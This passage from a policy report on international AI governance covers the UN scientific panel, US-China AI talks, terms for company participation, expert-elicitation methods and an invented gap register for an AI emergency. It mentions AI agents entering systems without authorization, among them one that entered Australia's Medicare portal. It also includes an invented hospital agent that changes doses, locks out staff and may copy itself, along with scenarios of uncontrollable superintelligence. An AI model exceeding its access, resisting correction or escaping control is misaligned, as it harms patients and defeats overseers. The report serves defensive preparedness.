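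They therefore proposed two reports. Scientists and government officials would write a broad report together at the UN over a cycle of several years, covering benefits as well as risks. Another organisation would publish a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would control its text and could take on uncertain subjects, such as forecasts, that governments might politicise. Governments might endorse its questions but would have little other say. The two organisations would share advisers and run joint events, but each would publish without waiting for the other.

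Both reports now exist, and they divide the subject roughly as Pouget and colleagues suggested. But the UN's panel consists of independent scientists who report every year, and governments discuss each report only after publication. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this design, arguing that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the material on advanced AI and still lose the main benefit of working there, which is that governments find it harder to reject findings they helped write.

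So far there is little sign of dilution. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a private forum in July 2026 thought the UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* were converging on the same risks, though Yoshua Bengio leads both. The loss of government involvement may matter more. The UN panel's remit lasts only three years, and the Global Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more. The narrow report has no permanent host either, although Pouget and colleagues had wanted one with long-term funding.

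### Should AI have its own IPCC?

The case for copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is that governments approve its summaries line by line, which commits them to the findings. Pouget and colleagues add that the officials who take part learn from the process. Many later work on national policy or in other negotiations, already knowing the evidence and one another.

The first objection to the IPCC model is that it is slow. An IPCC cycle takes at least five years. At the rates the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can do would double more than eight times in that period. Climate scientists can also rely on published research and shared measurements, whereas nobody systematically collects data on what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Finally, line-by-line approval would let the US and Chinese governments veto any sentence about their own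 companies, on a subject that both treat as a matter of national power.

The IPCC's record is another reason for caution. Pouget and colleagues, who recommended the model for the UN, concede that later bodies like it have not gained the same influence and that the IPCC has become more politicised. Critics have accused it of softening its predictions to reach political agreement.

Two other UN-related bodies give governments a smaller role:

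- The biodiversity panel, IPBES, lets governments help define the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, but usually in less detail. Its authors can use government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as journal articles, and a cycle takes about three years. A 2019 review suggested that it should do more to reach the people who would use its work.
- The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but not approve them. The General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in a resolution.

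The AI panel most resembles the radiation committee. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. Still, governments could have more influence without slowing the panel much if they chose some of its questions at the start and promised to respond to its findings by a fixed date, while the scientists kept control of the text. This would commit governments less than joint approval would, but a government that had asked a question would find it awkward to ignore the answer.

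### Three objections to expert panels

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the panel has not yet found a balance between science and politics. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement would damage the panel's credibility, but isolation from governments could make its findings irrelevant. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such role for governments. The two sides agreed on a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides those rules.

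The panel can deal with part of this by publishing clear rules on conflicts of interest, review and disagreement. Only the General Assembly could give governments the formal role that the developing countries asked for. Oweke also reports that governments wanted to protect the panel from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. An agency could use a helpful secretariat to steer the report towards its own programmes.

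In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) argues that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and asks only how more countries can join in. The UN's scientific panel warns that a few companies in a few countries control AI, yet it favours expansion that depends on those companies' money and equipment. A country might build its own data centre and still run it with Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI models. McNeil expects a global AI fund to have the same problem if companies contribute much of what it gives out.

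McNeil is right that "balanced" analysis of risks and opportunities does not remove the politics, because someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity. But the assumption does not come only from industry. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. A panel that questioned whether poorer countries should adopt AI at all might well lose the governments it most needs to include. The panel could partly address McNeil's concern by studying which kinds of adoption leave a country able to change supplier.

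Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long argued that ordinary people chosen by lot can make good decisions together, partly because they think about problems in more varied ways than an elite. Her argument suggests a citizens' assembly on AI that would question the experts and then say which risks people are willing to accept, and in return for which benefits.

A citizens' assembly would be no better than an expert panel at finding out whether a ministry can order a data centre to shut down. But experts have no special authority over political questions, such as how much human control is enough, and Asilomar shows what can happen when scientists leave the public out. An assembly may also have as much trouble as an expert panel in getting a government to follow its recommendations. In France, a convention of 150 citizens drew up climate policies in 2019 and 2020. President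 Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them.

### Scientists from rival states

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together privately. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started them in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants speak for themselves, as at Pugwash.

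At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they proposed that each country set up an AI safety authority to prepare for emergencies. The authorities would register advanced models, receive incident reports, agree on tripwires that set off a response, and prepare contingency plans. An international body would bring them together. Developers would have to present strong evidence of safety before deploying a model above a certain capability level, and governments would pay for research on how to check one another's compliance.

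The Venice plan is more practical than most of the appeals leaders made in 2026, because it gives a specific office in each country a list of jobs. It also shows that experts from rival states can agree on a good deal before their governments do. Its influence is hard to trace. Several Chinese participants have access to officials, and emergency preparedness for AI has since become a stated priority in China, but officials there had other reasons to worry about AI. No document links the plan to that priority as clearly as the 1962 Pugwash proposal for black boxes can be linked to a Soviet negotiating position.

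### What has the US-China dialogue done?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Little else followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

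The two leaders met again in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and hold the next round of talks in November. The two governments give different accounts of which round was the first. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the first round had already taken place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American side described the November talks as the first.

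Since September, the US and China have said more about what they want from their AI dialogue than about what they have built. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the dialogue would share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Weeks earlier Kevin Rudd, then speaking for the Asia Society, a New York think tank, had said he understood the channel was already running. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because an alert can go unread even when the channel works, as happened in Australia, where an urgent email warning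 from OpenAI went unread for a day and a half.

Chinese officials seem to see the gap too. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported what the Chinese side hoped to discuss in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would first have to define what counts as a major risk. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

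The clearest political result came on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement also leaves unclear what counts as a major operation, and whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds counts as involved.

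Experts could help by supplying concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few of these. One model might be a real case reported by CCTV, citing CNN, in which American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer looked into the intelligence report and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Officers from both countries could work through similar invented cases without revealing how their own systems work.

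The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, which gives it senior leaders and regular meetings but also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, had suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports separately to create a better atmosphere. The leaders still met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The governments planned the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

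Even if the US-China dialogue succeeds, the two governments can't speak for the rest. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### China's own organisation

China is also building a body outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by July 2026, Tanner and colleagues report. It will probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, which should appeal to the many governments that rank AI capacity above safety. That same month, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their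 methods for evaluating models.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the summer. Neither organisation yet does what the UN panel or the safety institutes do. If both begin to set testing standards, a model could pass in one bloc and fail in the other, and governments would have two sets of experts to cite. Scientists could reduce that risk fairly cheaply by running both sets of tests on the same openly available model and publishing the differences.

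### What companies know, and on what terms they should take part

Only a developer knows how its unreleased models behave, how often its agents break out of their limits during training, and what it decided not to publish. Without OpenAI's email, the Australian government might never have learned that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. A convening that excludes companies will therefore miss much of the evidence.

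The companies also have a great deal to lose from its findings. Industry pays for much AI research, and Oweke argues that this favours commercial uses over the study of effects on society. He points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of these companies. The four are a small minority, but they may be the only members who know whether a technical claim is true, and others may defer to them.

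Some bodies have gone much further. In July 2026, a UN agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. The commission's members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy aim that could also bring those companies many customers.

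Four terms would let experts use what companies know without handing over the conclusions.

**Disclosure.** Everyone who takes part should publish their employer, shareholdings and research funding, as members of the ozone technology panel do.

An employee of an AI developer should answer questions about the developer's models and then leave while the others judge them. The employee should also leave when the group judges a close rival, since they could gain from a harsh verdict.

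Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries receive confidential data from companies, remove what is sensitive and pass on the rest. They think national safety institutes could do this. If five developers each reported how often their agents entered systems without authorization, an institute could check the figures and give the experts the total and the range, without naming the developers. Rivals would then learn little about one another, which the race model suggests is safer. But the total would hide whether one developer's agents caused most of the break-ins, so a regulator should see each developer's named figures.

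**Companies would have no veto over the text.** A company could have, say, two weeks to correct factual errors and ask the experts to leave out a trade secret. The experts would decide whether to agree, and they would note in the report where they had left something out. Without these notes, a company could remove an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

Companies might refuse to cooperate on these terms. Pouget and colleagues mention reporting requirements and legal protection for those who share accurate information as possible incentives. One participant in their workshop said that companies were already interested in such an arrangement, though they might be less interested once asked for the data.

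Engineering questions call for a looser approach. The ozone panel relied on firms with opposing interests to check one another. AI developers compete, but they may all want to play down the need for limits. A working group on how to contain an escaped model should therefore include not just developers but also cloud providers, banks and hospitals, which would bear much of the damage.

### How should experts adopt their findings?

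The rule a panel uses to adopt findings affects the content of its findings. Suppose 30 members of a 40-person panel think a new model would probably help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the other 10 doubt it.

| Rule | What the panel might publish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, so that any member can block the text | "The model may offer relevant help in some circumstances." | One member can make the finding too vague to use |
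| Majority vote | "The model would probably help." | Readers can't see how many disagreed or why |
| Majority finding with recorded dissent | "The model would probably help. Ten members disagree, because the only trial tested planning and not laboratory work." | Opponents of any action can quote the dissent alone |

Consensus works best when the parties will have to carry out the result themselves. A treaty on sharing incident reports is of little use if the country with the most incidents voted against it. Consensus can also make a strong finding more persuasive, as with the IPCC's 2021 statement that human influence on the climate was "unequivocal". It is a poor rule for an urgent warning, since a single government or company employee could delay the warning.

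A majority vote is quicker, but it can make a scientific question look like a contest between camps. Governments that dislike the answer may also try to place friendly experts on the panel, because each extra vote would count.

For scientific findings, recorded dissent seems the better choice. It keeps the main sentence clear and shows a minister where the uncertainty is. In the example, it also shows the next step, a laboratory trial. The first *International AI Safety Report* used a form of recorded dissent. When Ireland's representative on the advisory panel thought the interim version's tone "excessively negative", the report printed the objection, so Ireland could record its view without delaying anyone.

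Members of an AI panel who disagree should dissent as individuals, give their reasons, and say what evidence would change their minds. The test ban experts issued national statements in 1959, from which readers learned more about the three governments' positions than about seismology.

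## How would a convening find the gaps and get them closed?

Experts and officials can find gaps in preparedness by imagining a few emergencies, listing the tasks each would require, and checking who has the power and the means to do them. They can then estimate how long each gap would take to close and test their answers in an exercise. To get the gaps closed, they can record each one in a register, assign it to an office, and test again later.

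### Choosing the emergencies

Canada has tried the first part of this. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers started from three uncertainties about AI in 2030: how capable it is, whether people can reliably control it, and how many developers compete at the frontier. Five levels of capability, two of control and three of competition gave 30 combinations, and the organisers kept five. Three of these involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

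| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, with key abilities still missing | People gradually lose their part in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that their owners can control | War between the owners |
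| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that its owner can control | Worldwide tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction |

The organisers preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They think humans are highly unlikely to be able to control superintelligence, but they included a future in which humans do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

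Participants discussed variants of the scenarios in groups. The group that imagined China as the only owner of a superintelligence identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The group that imagined an American owner feared nuclear war but also debated benefits. Both views may be sound, but the contrast is probably partly due to who attended, since several participants described the United States as an ally.

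Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the resulting policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one of them. The first group includes incident monitoring, plans for a coordinated emergency response and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The second includes the ability to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. Governments would normally carry out the first group and only prepare the second, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that they may need to carry out both as soon as possible, because AI could change suddenly and the cost is modest compared with the danger.

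However, some of the bets conflict, so a government can draft policies for all of them but cannot fully carry them all out. The report recommends removing regulatory obstacles to rapid AI adoption for a stall, but international limits on overall adoption, if necessary, for the Precarious Precipice.

The workshop's priorities included an "AI mission office", protection for whistleblowers, and international monitoring of AI capabilities with agreed triggers. The list gives no responsible department, budget or deadline for any of these. The Federation of American Scientists similarly presented its own policy options for discussion only. The Canadian organisers called their findings preliminary, and several participants said such a mix of people had never discussed the subject together before. But the workshop only identified what governments ought to have, and did not establish which Canadian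 office lacked it.

To find gaps, organisers should choose emergencies that require different tasks, even if the AI involved is similar. They can begin with one that requires many tasks and add another only if it requires something new. An AI agent that disrupts hospitals would test detection and shutdown. A stolen model would test whether police can act abroad. The sudden loss of a foreign model, which Britain experienced in 2026, would test how public services manage without it. An agent that disrupts ports would probably add little to these three.

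Any small set of scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that estimates from a few scenarios may be only a lower bound on the total risk. For the same reason, a short gap register is weak evidence that a country is prepared.

### Checking powers and means

For each task, organisers need to find out who has the legal authority to do it and who is able to do it. Lawyers should cite the law that gives an office its power. The office should name the person on duty at night and the equipment that person would use, rather than just say that the ministry would handle it.

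In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment, disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the health department had a plan with roles for national and local bodies but had not tested it locally. When the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead.

Governments can already examine their readiness for AI with UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), but its purpose is to help countries apply the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's 193 members adopted in 2021. A consultant or research organisation answers a long questionnaire on law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. A national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups supports this work. The result is a report on the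 country and a roadmap for improving its institutions.

The method has some good features. UNESCO does not rank countries, which gives them less reason to exaggerate. It asks whether a national AI strategy has a budget and a body in charge of it and, for many laws and policies, whether anyone has assessed how well they work. That last question would have made many of the pandemic scores more useful.

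But UNESCO's assessment does not measure whether a country could handle an AI emergency. The nearest questions are about the country's score on a cybersecurity index, remedies for people harmed by AI, and whether regulators or courts can demand information about how a system works. UNESCO also asks for the distance to the closest data centre, but not whether anyone could order that data centre to stop a dangerous system. It does not ask who would detect an emergency, warn other countries or ask them for help, or whether officials have practised responding to one.

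This is a reasonable limit for a tool about ethics, and the tool would be easy to extend because UNESCO encourages teams to add details it has not requested. India's 2026 report drew on consultations with more than 600 participants, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. The UN Development Programme runs similar national assessments and had completed 26 by July 2026, with ten more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). Adding a page of emergency questions to both programmes could reach dozens of governments without another summit.

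### Asking experts separately

Lawyers can look up whether a ministry has a power, but experts have to estimate how long a new law will take and how soon an emergency might require it. If they discuss such questions before writing down their own answers, the most senior or confident person may influence everyone else.

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator sends everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and invites people to revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the facilitator usually takes the median of the final answers.

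Suppose seven experts estimate how many months a country needs to give a ministry the power to halt an AI system, and answer 6, 9, 12, 24, 24, 30 and 36. The median is 24. But the expert who said 6 may know of an emergency law that ministers could extend without a new act of parliament. If lawyers confirm this, the others will probably lower their estimates in the next round.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than combined answers from people who had no contact in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students and simplified versions of the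 procedure, so they are only a rough guide to how specialists would do.

Delphi normally counts every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each question, an expert gives three figures:

- a low one, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below it;
- a middle one, which is equally likely to be too high or too low;
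- a high one, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is above it.

The organisers include some questions, often about ten, whose answers they know and the experts do not. One might be how long Ireland's health service took to recover all its servers after a ransomware attack in May 2021 (about four months).

Cooke then calculates two scores. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The weight is

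weight = accuracy score × information score,

or zero if accuracy falls below a chosen limit, and the organisers scale the weights to add up to 1.

For example, one expert answers ten test questions. The true value falls outside the expert's range once, and the other nine true values split almost evenly above and below the expert's middle estimates, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.68. Another expert's ranges miss the true value six times, three times on each side, for a score of about 0.002. If the minimum score is 0.05, the second expert has no influence, however precise the estimates look.

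In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies. The true answers to a study's main questions rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. On a measure that combines accuracy and information, the weighted estimates beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because their ranges were narrower, even though they were somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was testing his own method, however. An expert who knows a lot about past ransomware may also still be wrong about AI agents.

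Both methods depend on good experts. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both a specialist field and how AI systems behave in practice. Some researchers therefore use AI models as simulated experts, which is quicker and cheaper. But a model's estimates reflect its training data, and it would be estimating the danger of systems much like itself. A model might help prepare questions or look for missing reasons, but its estimates should not count as votes.

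A one-day convening can use a short version of Delphi. Experts send in estimates beforehand, spend an hour discussing the reasons for the biggest differences, and then write down new estimates privately. Cooke's method needs more preparation, which is worthwhile when an estimate would decide a large budget.

### Trying it with the people who would act

Next, organisers should hold a tabletop exercise with the people who would have to respond. For the hospital emergency, they might include the duty officer at the health ministry, a hospital pharmacist, a cloud provider's night engineer and the lawyer who would draft a shutdown order. Senior officials are useful too, but they may not know who is on call overnight.

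The facilitator gives the participants information as it would arrive in a real emergency. For example, two hospitals report wrong prescriptions at 2 a.m., and a hospital in another country reports the same an hour later. If an official says someone would contact the cloud provider, the facilitator asks the official to find the number and call it. The lawyer writes the order. Observers note how long each step takes and where the response stops.

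Organisers can test parts of the system without warning anyone. Before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government's public tip-off address about Medicare, a test email might have revealed that an urgent message sent there could wait a day and a half. Participants will be more honest if organisers promise to report the failures of offices and procedures, not of individuals.

Exercises and expert estimates reveal different problems. Officials running an exercise may find within ten minutes that the emergency contact list is out of date, which experts may never discover even if they correctly predict that a law will take two years. But the officials may still have no idea how soon they will need the list.

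### An illustration with three countries

This example is invented. A company in country A sells an AI agent that manages prescriptions and beds for hospitals in countries A, B and C. The agent runs in a data centre in B. After an update, it starts changing doses and locking out staff who try to correct them. Hospitals in C are affected, but the developer and the data centre are in other countries.

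Officials in C score their readiness for each of eight tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nobody is responsible, and 2 means an office is responsible but lacks the powers or means. A score of 3 means the office has both but has never practised, 4 means it has succeeded in a national exercise, and 5 means it has succeeded in an exercise with the other two countries.

Severity, also scored from 1 to 5, is how much harm would follow if C failed at the task. Experts estimate how many months C needs to close the gap, and how many months remain until there is a 10 per cent chance that an incident will have required the task. The shortfall is the first estimate minus the second, so a positive number means C would be late. Smaller incidents will probably require detection, warnings and public information first, while compensation claims come after the harm.

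| Task for country C | Readiness | Severity | Months to close the gap | Months before it may be needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that an AI agent is causing the errors | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Attribute them to a particular agent and operator | 2 | 3 | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| Notify A and B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Order a halt | 1 | 5 | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| Carry out the halt | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
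| Assist hospitals that have lost their systems | 3 | 5 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Inform the public | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Compensate patients | 1 | 2 | 36 | 24 | +12 |

UNESCO's questionnaire directly covers only compensation.

If C ranked the gaps by severity alone, it would put detection, ordering a halt, carrying out a halt and helping hospitals joint first, and compensation last. When the gaps are ranked by shortfall, ordering a halt and compensation are joint first, followed by attribution and detection. Help for hospitals comes last because C has twelve months to organise it and needs only six.

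Compensation is still less important than a halt. The shortfall determines when C has to start, and severity how much staff and money to commit. One lawyer could start comparing the three countries' liability laws now, while a larger team worked on the power to order a halt. C can put off the work on hospital assistance for up to six months.

**C needs an interim measure when the shortfall is positive and the severity is 4 or 5.** Here, that applies to detection and ordering a halt. For detection, C could give every hospital pharmacist a page of warning signs and a phone number that someone always answers. For the halt, a law in C would not bind a data centre in B, so the permanent solution requires an agreement with B and takes 24 months. In the meantime, C's health ministry could sign a contract with the developer and the data centre that requires them to suspend the agent in C's hospitals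 within an hour of a call from a named office. Such a contract might take two months. The companies might still refuse, or the agent might have copied itself elsewhere, so hospitals should also practise disconnecting the agent and working on paper.

The table does not show that some tasks depend on others. C could train engineers in ten months to carry out a halt, but they would have no order to carry out until month 24. The real shortfall is therefore 24 − 12 = 12 months. Once the interim contract is in place, the engineers would still need attribution to know which agent to stop. C can provide attribution from month 18, which reduces the shortfall to six months. It could save more time by agreeing to suspend every AI agent with access to prescriptions, although that would also stop harmless ones.

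The least certain numbers in the table are the estimates of how many months remain before each task may be needed. Suppose the experts' estimates for a serious incident run from 6 to 36 months. C's power to order a halt could then be ready anywhere from 18 months late to 12 months early. Whichever date is right, that power takes six months longer to put in place than attribution does, so work on it should start first. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which remedy is worth most. Officials should check whether their ranking holds across the range of estimates before arguing about the exact figure.

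### Getting a gap closed

Each gap then needs an entry in the register. An entry for the missing power to order a halt might look like this, again with invented details.

| Part of the entry | What C writes |
|---|---|
| Gap | No office can order the agent's operator to stop it |
| Evidence | Lawyers found no such power, and in the exercise the duty officer called three ministries and none would sign an order |
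| Responsible body | The health ministry, under a named director |
| Budget | Two lawyers and one engineer for two years |
| Deadline | Month 24 |
| Interim measure | A contract with the developer and data centre by month 2, which expires in month 24 unless the minister publicly renews it |
| Later test | An unannounced night exercise in month 26, with a different hospital system |

The interim measure has an expiry date because officials may otherwise treat the contract as good enough and stop work on the law. The director needs a budget that officials cannot easily divert to other work, as they did after Exercise Cygnus. A finance official should therefore attend the last day of the convening, when participants assign responsibility for closing the gaps.

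Governments should also have to reply publicly by a fixed date. American transport safety law offers a precedent. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. The answer must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable or reasons for refusing. The Board cannot force the department to agree. C's government could promise the same kind of reply to every entry in its register.

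Someone independent should report on progress at least once a year. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that an organisation should not audit an AI developer to which it also provides services. The same principle applies to governments, so the experts who helped the health ministry plan its halt power should not decide whether the plan works. C could give that job to its parliament's auditor. The auditor should count a gap as closed only when the office has passed the test, not when it has published guidance. In an international convening, each country's auditor could use the same 1 to 5 scale, and the countries could send observers to one another's exercises.

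The register will also go out of date. Most participants in the same workshop thought that risk models needed updating whenever the evidence changed substantially, not only at fixed intervals. Such a change could be the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each estimate so that someone can notice when an assumption no longer holds. For instance, C's estimate for the interim contract depends on the agent running in only one data centre. If the developer adds a second in another country, C has to revise the entry.

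Each exercise should change the details, or officials will learn the answers from the previous one. AI is changing too quickly to wait as long between tests as the Geneva seismologists did, so C could run a small test of one task every few months and a full exercise with A and B every year or two.

### What to publish

Publishing a list of weaknesses can help someone who wants to exploit them, but keeping it secret can protect officials from embarrassment and leave the gaps open. Britain did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, four years after the exercise and well into a pandemic that the report might have helped with.

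C should withhold any detail in the register that a capable attacker could not already find in public sources but could use before the gap closes. It should withhold the detail until the responsible office passes its test, and publish everything else. In every case it should publish the task in general terms, the responsible body, the deadline and whether the body has met it.

Under this rule, C would publish the fact that no office can order a halt, because anyone can already learn this from its laws. It would withhold the fact that one hospital took nine hours to notice changed doses, and the name of the software involved. Attribution is a harder case, because some attackers might expect to escape punishment if C announced that it could not trace AI agents. C could say publicly only that its work on tracing agents was behind schedule, and give the details to the auditor and a parliamentary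 committee cleared to read them.

Withheld details need a time limit too, because otherwise an office could keep a gap secret forever by failing to close it. After 18 months, the auditor should decide whether each detail still needs protection and publish how many remain secret.

A and B need to know more than the public, but not everything. Participants in the workshop on risk models favoured giving different audiences different levels of detail. They also thought the structure of a model was often more useful to share than its exact values, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. C could therefore tell B that C's plan depends on a data centre in B without revealing how slowly C's hospitals detect errors.

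The workshop participants also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a weakness before a remedy exists. C could offer this protection for prompt and honest reports, but still hold the company liable for any harm its agent had done.
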